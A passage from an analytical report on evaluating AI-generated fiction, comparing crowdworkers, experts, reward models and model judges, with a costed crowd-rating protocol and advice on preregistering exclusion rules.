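| 300 pairs by award-winning authors and writing students | Experts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| 1,959 pairs of chatbot answers | The public, on Arena | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
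| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

The first row makes the edit-trained model look better than it is. Pangram doesn't measure quality, yet it got every pair in that row right, so recognising machine text is enough to do well there. Without that row, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, which reduces the edit-trained model's lead from ten points to four.

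The edit-trained model did no better than guessing at predicting the public's votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are broader and noisier than experts' judgements. Taste could also explain some of the difference, as trained writers and general readers tended to have opposite preferences when they judged imitations of famous authors.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model could improve new writing. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts, and versions of the same two models trained on the writers' edits revised each draft 20 times. The reward model then picked the best revision of each draft. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked three texts.

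| Text | Average rank |
|---|---|
| The reward model's pick | 1.58 |
| A revision chosen at random | 2.09 |
| The first draft | 2.26 |

The texts in the first two rows came from the same editing process, so the gap between them shows what the reward model added. The writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time overall. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore rely on large score differences and ignore small ones.

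This experiment is a much weaker test of a reward model than Alibaba's was. Picking the best of 20 revisions only selects from text that the writing model already produces, whereas training against the score can lead it to produce text that nobody has checked. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a model against their score, so it is unclear how reliable the score would be under training.

The edit-trained model did poorly on whole stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,133 sets of four stories, and it picked the best one 24.0% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. In 509 of those sets, the right answer was the only story by a person, so a model that reliably preferred human writing, as this one had in the earlier test, would have scored at least 45%. The human stories came from Reddit and were longer than the paragraphs in its training data, so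 it may have learned what a well-edited paragraph looks like without learning much about stories.

### Votes, readership and published fiction

Xia and colleagues at Tsinghua University were building their own story reward model. They spent about $10,000 on the test of 1,133 sets, including the software for collecting judgements, or just under $9 per set. The annotators were students of English with bachelor's degrees.

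Four language models first scored the machine-written stories. In 394 sets where the models mostly agreed, the students only checked the models' ranking, which stood if a student couldn't decide. The students made their own judgements in the 230 sets where the models disagreed strongly.

In the other sets, the researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked the students to confirm it. They started with 600 such sets and dropped 91 because the students were unsure, which leaves the 509 in the test. So the students apparently never decided that a machine's story was better. That is surprising for amateur stories from Reddit and suggests that the way the researchers asked influenced the answers.

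For training, they needed far more data and got it without hiring anyone to judge pairs. They built about 100,000 pairs in four ways:

| Source | Pairs | Which story counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stories on Douban, a Chinese website | 6,000 | The one with more readers |
| Human stories that a model deliberately spoiled | 30,000 | The original |
| Continuations of human stories by models | 10,000 | The one by a model that had seen the real continuation |
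| Stories by pairs of models | About 54,000 | The larger model's story, or another model's choice |

Only the first row records what readers chose, and readership is a rough measure of quality because a story can attract readers through its title, subject or author.

The second and third rows use published fiction as the standard. The researchers first tried the simplest version, training a reward model on pairs in which the human continuation always beat the machine's. It scored below 30% on their test, close to guessing. They suspect that it had learned to recognise superficial marks of human writing and ignored the quality of the story. They hid those marks by letting a model use the human continuation as a guide and treating the model's version as the better one.

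Developers can also train a model directly on books, without a reward model. After training on living authors' books, GPT-4o imitated them well enough that even trained writers slightly preferred its passages. Alibaba trained its story-writing model on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels before training it with rewards.

The best version of the Tsinghua model picked the right story 75.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the same model before training and 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the existing systems. In a separate test, annotators ranked 16 new stories for each of about 100 premises. The model's pick ranked below a rival reward model's pick in fewer than 30% of cases.

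To find out which pairs mattered, the researchers replaced one source at a time with pairs of stories by large and small models. Without the readership pairs, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.9%, which could easily be chance. It fell to 72.8% without the guided continuations and to 69.9% without the spoiled stories, the largest of the three groups. Each source raised accuracy by about 0.2 points per thousand pairs, so there is no sign that real readers' choices were more useful than artificial pairs.

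The Tsinghua model seems to favour stories with an unusually uneven mix of very short and very long sentences. The stories it chose were more uneven in this way than those the test counted as best. The researchers suggest that it learned from the human stories to treat this unevenness as a sign of quality. A writing model trained against its scores might produce stories with uneven sentence lengths, just as earlier models produced long answers.

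Reward models in general also seem better at judging polish than storytelling. The Tsinghua researchers sorted their sets of stories by what most distinguished the best one, and most of the systems they tested did better when that was fluency than when it was characterisation. This fits the idea that training exaggerates raters' liking for smooth prose. But nobody seems to have traced fluency from raters' choices to finished stories, as Singhal and colleagues did with length.

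### Can a model judge stand in for people?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge writing. The best evidence for this practice comes from *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for writing film scripts. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare scripts of about 10,000 words and had five professional screenwriters check its verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the screenwriters' majority 90.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.83). The screenwriters also agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.69).

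Models wrote all of these scripts, so we can't tell from this test whether GPT-4.1 favours machine writing over human writing. Some of the verdicts were probably also easy. GPT-4.1 answered five questions about each pair, including which script stuck more closely to the premise. In the main experiments, it declared a tie on that question about half the time, but almost never on the other four. If the 90.2% agreement covers all five questions, a judge could achieve some of it just by knowing which question it was answering. Gu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the screenwriters judged.

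Model judges do much worse when one of the texts is by a person. Xia and colleagues tested a scoring method that other researchers often use for stories. It found the best story in 94% of the sets written entirely by machines, but in only 54% of the sets that included a human story. The 94% may be too high, because model votes helped decide the right answers for those sets.

GPT-4o did worse still in the editing project's tests, disagreeing with the experts on 92.5% of the pairs that compared a person's writing with a machine's. Chakrabarty and colleagues also show a model choosing its own version of a restaurant scene over the original by the 2022 Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, describing its version as "tighter and more focused". Training a writing model on such judgements would teach it to write less like Ernaux. The more recent o3 got 67.7% of the human-machine pairs right, so this bias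 may be shrinking.

On the evidence so far, a model judge is a poor substitute for an expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the screenwriters' choice 60% and 62% of the time. In the study of imitations of famous authors, two trained writers agreed with each other about 77% to 84% of the time. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the texts were different.

General readers look easier to replace with a model. The four language models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested without examples matched general readers' votes between 55% and 60% of the time, and o3 scored highest. (Their text gives the top score as DeepSeek-R1's 57%, but their table has o3 at 59.6%.) Two general readers judging the same imitations agreed only about 55% to 63% of the time, so a model may predict one reader's choice about as well as another reader does.

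A thousand judgements from one model can't replace those of a thousand readers, because they mostly repeat the same bias. Arena's voters, who are unpaid and judge all kinds of chatbot answers, may also not have the same preferences as crowdworkers rating fiction. None of these comparisons tests a model against paid crowdworkers on stories.

Asking several models and keeping only the pairs on which they agree, as Alibaba did, helps less than it seems to. If Gemini and Claude match the screenwriters 60% and 62% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 37.2% of pairs and both are wrong on 15.2%. They are therefore right 71% of the time when they agree. Requiring each model to give the same answer whichever text comes first may raise this a little. But if both models favour machine prose, their mistakes are related and they are right less often when they agree.

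All the model judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better. Any model judge can be tested by including human writing among the pairs and comparing the model's choices with those of the people it is supposed to replace.

### Where the expert judgements go

A model judge costs far less than a human one, especially for long texts. Gu and colleagues paid $1.68 for the 523,000 tokens their system used to write one script, or about $3.20 per million. At that rate, a model could read two 10,000-word scripts for roughly 9 cents. A screenwriter reading 250 words a minute would take 80 minutes and cost $67 at $50 an hour.

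The table compares the sources of training judgements. The price for general readers assumes five minutes per comparison at $15 an hour, and the price for trained writers is what the study of author imitations paid. The price of an edit is a guess, based on 12 minutes' work at $50 an hour.

| Source | Cost of each | Largest amount in these projects | Main known bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
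| Comparisons by ordinary raters | $1.25 | 19,600 pairs | Length | Reward model predicted 61.5% of choices, and answers more than doubled in length |
| Votes and readership | Close to nothing | 100,000 pairs | Length and popularity | 70% of choices predicted on technical answers, but little measurable gain on stories |
| Expert comparisons | $7.50 | Over 4,000 pairs | The tastes of the experts hired | 68.3% agreement with screenwriters |
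| Experts' edits | About $10 | 1,282 paragraphs | Faults typical of short machine-written passages | 66% agreement with writers, but no better than guessing on whole stories |
| Published fiction | The text and any licence | About 40,000 pairs built from stories | Confuses human style with quality | Below 30% when used directly, but useful after changes |
| Model judges | Under 10 cents | Some of about 54,000 pairs by models | Machine prose and the order of the texts | 60% to 62% agreement with screenwriters |

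These prices help to explain why the projects limit their use of expert judgements. At $7.50 each, 100,000 expert comparisons for training would cost $750,000, while 500 for a test would cost $3,750. Li and colleagues say they added pairs on which models agreed because professional annotations are "expensive and limited in scale". Xia and colleagues, who also wanted to reduce the cost of human judgement, spent their $10,000 on the test and generated the training pairs automatically.

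Chakrabarty and colleagues had two professional writers produce five sample explanations of why one paragraph was better than another, or of what was good or bad about a single paragraph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used these as examples to write explanations for the rest of the training data.

Companies that pay writers to produce scoring guides are probably following the same logic, though neither the job listings nor the workers' accounts give cost as the reason.

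If developers use experts mainly for tests, they can find out that a model has drifted away from what experts admire, but the model still learns from the cheaper judgements. They can train several versions and keep the one that experts like best, which works only if at least one of them is good. To change what the model is trained to produce, they would have to add expert judgements to the training data. The Alibaba and Salesforce projects suggest that a few thousand may be enough to make a measurable difference.

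## When is crowd rating good enough, and how should it be run?

Crowd ratings of stories are good enough for checking whether a story follows its prompt, detecting large differences between story-generating programs, and finding out what general readers like. They are a poor way to judge which of two good programs writes more coherent or original stories. Even the suitable uses need a more careful set-up than most published studies describe.

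### What studies leave out

The survey by Karpinska and colleagues covered 45 papers from three leading conferences, in which Mechanical Turk workers judged generated stories, metaphors, puns and similar text. Of these, 32 did not state what qualifications workers needed, 35 did not state what they paid workers, and 14 did not give the number of raters. All the text was in English, but only 11 papers mentioned limiting the task to English-speaking countries or testing workers' English. Only one reported the actual time workers spent on the task. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the raters were able to understand the text or had a reason to read it carefully.

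*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger assessment of research on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing", and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fill in a 26-item form for every rating or labelling task it found. This produced 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. To check the method, 12 researchers coded 41 other papers by hand. Gemini matched their agreed answers about as well as two researchers matched each other (average Krippendorff's alpha 0.61, against 0.59).

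| Share of tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used crowdworkers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Did not report whether raters were paid | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Reported the total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Reported training the raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Made the full instructions available | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Reported how many people judged each item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Reported checking or filtering the ratings afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |

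Reporting improved on most counts but got worse on those in the last two rows. Readers need to know how many people rated each item to estimate how reliable an average is, and what filtering was done to see whose ratings are missing.

Papers reported a steadily growing share of relevant details until 2021, but that share grew more slowly after 2022, even though the field's main association introduced a reporting checklist that year. Studies in which people judge a program's output, such as story evaluations, left out more of these details than studies that build datasets.

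The fall in crowdsourcing is one of the less certain figures, because Gemini matched the researchers' answers about how a study recruited its raters only 59% of the time. The search terms also favoured papers that emphasise their raters, so reporting across the field may be worse than the table suggests. Some studies may have trained their raters without reporting it.

### Questions that suit a crowd

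Crowdworkers and teachers agreed that GPT-2's grammar was about as good as people's. Gehrmann and colleagues report that crowdworkers were better at judging the language of summaries than their content. But grammar scores will seldom help in choosing between newer models if even GPT-2 rarely made grammatical mistakes.

Relevance to the prompt showed the largest gap when Karpinska's workers rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side, and the teachers found it the easiest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories.

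Crowdworkers in Xie, Cohn and Lau's study scored human stories more than a point above those from BART-based systems. Small differences are much harder to judge than large ones like this, even for a fixed panel. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three scored every model above the students, by between 9 and 31 points on average, so the panel could be trusted on that comparison. But its scores were not a reliable way to choose the best model, because the readers disagreed on which one that was. One reader also put Solar above Llama 3.1, while the other two put it below.

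When a study aims to measure what general readers like, a crowd's disagreement with trained writers is not an error, as Marco and colleagues would argue. Crowd ratings can measure this only if the raters read the stories and resemble the audience the researcher has in mind.

### Questions that don't

A developer who wants to know which model writes better prose by trained writers' standards should ask trained writers, because general readers did not share their clear preference for Claude over GPT-4o.

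Crowdworkers are poorly suited to rating the coherence of a long story because those who skim miss contradictions. Even with short stories, the crowd ratings in Chhun and colleagues' study were least reliable for coherence and surprise. Surprise was the closest of the six questions to originality.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from many earlier studies, and they suggest that raters agree more when the question is narrower. Crowdworkers who rated how funny 10,000 texts were had an alpha of only 0.12. Readers who rated the suspense of individual sentences reached 0.52 to 0.57. Two raters who decided whether a line of improvised dialogue accepted and built on the previous line had a kappa of 0.74, though they judged only 90 pairs of lines. Researchers may therefore be able to replace a broad question with several narrow ones, but a story's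 originality is hard to break down this way.

Using experts doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. *Articulation Upper Bounds* puts their agreement at a kappa of 0.27. Trained raters can still see large differences in creativity. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 trained annotators compared human and machine narratives and chose the human one as more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. Two machine narratives would probably be much harder to rank.

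### A protocol for rating stories

Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters whenever possible. For studies that must use crowdworkers, they recommend a language test, practice tasks, a limit on tasks per worker, filtering by the time workers actually spend, and showing human-written text next to machine-generated text.

Clark and colleagues recommend training raters with examples, asking them to explain their decisions, and publishing the instructions. They would rather replace ratings with tasks in which people use the text, such as writing a story with a program's help. But such tasks can be hard to run on a crowd platform. When the researchers asked workers to rewrite machine text to sound more human, fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work.

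The following protocol combines their advice with what later studies found.

1. **Decide whose opinion you want, and recruit those people.** *SRS-Stories* (2025) tested stories written for language learners. Its raters, from Prolific, had to be fluent in the story's language but have a different first language, because a native speaker would be the wrong judge of a story for learners.
2. **Show the human and machine stories for a prompt on the same page, in random order.** Raters who can compare them use the scale more consistently from one kind of story to the other.
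3. **Start with practice stories that range from bad to good.** Karpinska's teachers needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled. For relevance, the researcher can explain the right answers. For enjoyment there are none, so the practice should show the range without suggesting scores.
4. **Limit how much each person rates.** Otherwise a few people can decide the result. The limit still has to leave room for people to settle into the task. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people judged about 90 items each, so a typical person supplied under 2% of the judgements.
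5. **Measure the time between one submission and the next.** The platform's own timer can include time spent on other tasks.
6. **Include a story with a planted flaw.** *SRS-Stories* used one with its paragraphs out of order, obvious grammatical errors and none of the words the learners were studying. The researchers rejected anyone who scored it above 3 out of 5 on those points, which is a better test of reading than an ordinary attention check.
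7. **Repeat the study on another day with new raters.** Karpinska's averages shifted from day to day, and a lead that disappears on the second day is not worth reporting as a finding.
8. **Ask some raters to judge the same pages again a few weeks later.** If they mostly repeat their choices, disagreement between raters is more likely to reflect taste than guessing.
9. **Choose the number of raters from the smallest difference that matters.** The usual three per story are enough to find a large gap between programs, but not to score individual stories.
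10. **Publish the instructions, pay, raters per story, agreement and exclusions.** Other researchers can then tell a difference between programs from a difference between set-ups.

Raters can now have a chatbot write their explanations, so asking them to highlight the sentence that most affected their score might be a safer way to learn their reasons, though none of these studies tested that.

### Two programs and 200 prompts

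Suppose a developer wants to know which of two story-writing programs, A and B, general readers enjoy more. Each program writes a story of about 300 words for each of 200 prompts, and the developer finds a human story of the same length for each prompt. Each page shows the three stories for one prompt in random order. Raters score each story from 1 to 5 for relevance and for enjoyment. At 250 words a minute, reading a page takes 3.6 minutes, so allowing five minutes per page leaves 84 seconds for the six scores.

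The developer recruits people on Prolific who are fluent in English and read fiction for pleasure. Each person works for an hour and completes 12 pages:

- three practice pages, which contain nine stories
- eight pages that count
- one page with a planted flaw, a story that starts on the prompt and switches halfway to a different plot

The story changes subject halfway through because a rater who read only the opening could spot one that was off the subject from the first line.

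Six people rate each prompt, three on each of two days. That requires 1,200 pages, so 150 people rate eight pages each, and nobody supplies more than 1% of the ratings. If one in five people fails the checks, close to the 18.6% that Clark and colleagues rejected, the developer needs to recruit 38 more people. The developer pays everyone $15 an hour, including those whose ratings it excludes.

| Part of the study | People | Cost |
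|---|---|---|
| First day | 75 | $1,125 |
| Second day | 75 | $1,125 |
| Replacements for excluded raters | 38 | $570 |
| Repeat session two weeks later, 40 minutes | 40 of the same people | $400 |
| Total, before platform fees | | $3,220 |

The main study produces 1,200 enjoyment scores for each program and 1,200 for the human stories. If the standard deviation is 1.2 and the single-rating reliability is 0.18, as in the earlier studies, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.07, and the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19 points. Its power could be somewhat lower because each person's ratings of eight pages are not fully independent.

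The human stories give raters something to compare with. The developer shouldn't use them to test whether raters are careful, because a careful general reader may now prefer a machine's story to a person's.

The cost depends heavily on pay and reading speed. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) paid native English speakers $35 an hour to rate stories, and at that rate the plan would cost about $7,500. *SRS-Stories* allowed 45 minutes for eleven stories, or over four minutes each, while the plan allows 100 seconds. Its raters read in a second language, but a developer should still time a few people before setting the pay.

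Three experts could read all 200 pages in a combined 50 hours, which would cost $2,500 at $50 an hour, less than the crowd study. The reason to use the crowd anyway is that the developer wants to know what general readers enjoy, which three experts are poorly placed to say.

A developer with many more stories to judge could train a small group instead of recruiting new people each time. Xia and colleagues hired students of English and reviewed a random sample of their work after every 50 sets of stories, so they could catch a careless annotator early.

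### Can exclusions decide the winner?

Strict exclusion rules let researchers choose their result. Karpinska and colleagues' 40-second cut-off raised the average coherence rating of the human stories on one day by more than twice the difference the plan above is designed to detect. A researcher who tried cut-offs of 30, 40 and 60 seconds could report whichever one favoured the new program.

Some rules also leave room for judgement. Clark and colleagues excluded workers whose explanations were, for example, short, vague or impossible to interpret. The rule is reasonable, but two researchers applying it could exclude different workers.

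Trying several exclusion rules makes false findings more likely, even if the researcher is honest. If two programs are equally good, a standard significance test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five exclusion rules applied to the same ratings aren't independent, so the true chance would be between 5% and 23%.

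The remedy is to fix the rules before collecting any ratings and post them publicly with a date, a practice called preregistration. For the plan above, the developer could commit to these:

- Exclude anyone whose median time is under two minutes per page, which would mean reading at least 450 words a minute.
- Exclude anyone who scores the story with the planted flaw above 3 for relevance.
- Declare a winner on enjoyment only if the same program leads on both days and the 95% interval for the combined difference excludes zero.

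A small pilot, whose ratings are left out of the results, can show whether the cut-offs are sensible. Few researchers commit to cut-offs in advance. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of papers on generated text even stated their hypotheses.

Rules for excluding raters should be based on how people worked, not what they preferred. Gehrmann and colleagues warn against dropping raters just because they disagree with the rest, since the disagreement may come from taste. Dropping them would also automatically raise the agreement coefficient and make the remaining ratings look more reliable than they are.

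Even a two-minute minimum fixed in advance will exclude some people who read fast and well, and no rule will catch every kind of cheating. The developer should publish the result with and without the exclusions, and label any exclusion added later as unplanned. If program A leads by 0.3 either way, the exclusions hardly matter. If it leads only after the exclusions, the result depends on whether the excluded people were careless, and the developer should collect more ratings before claiming a winner.
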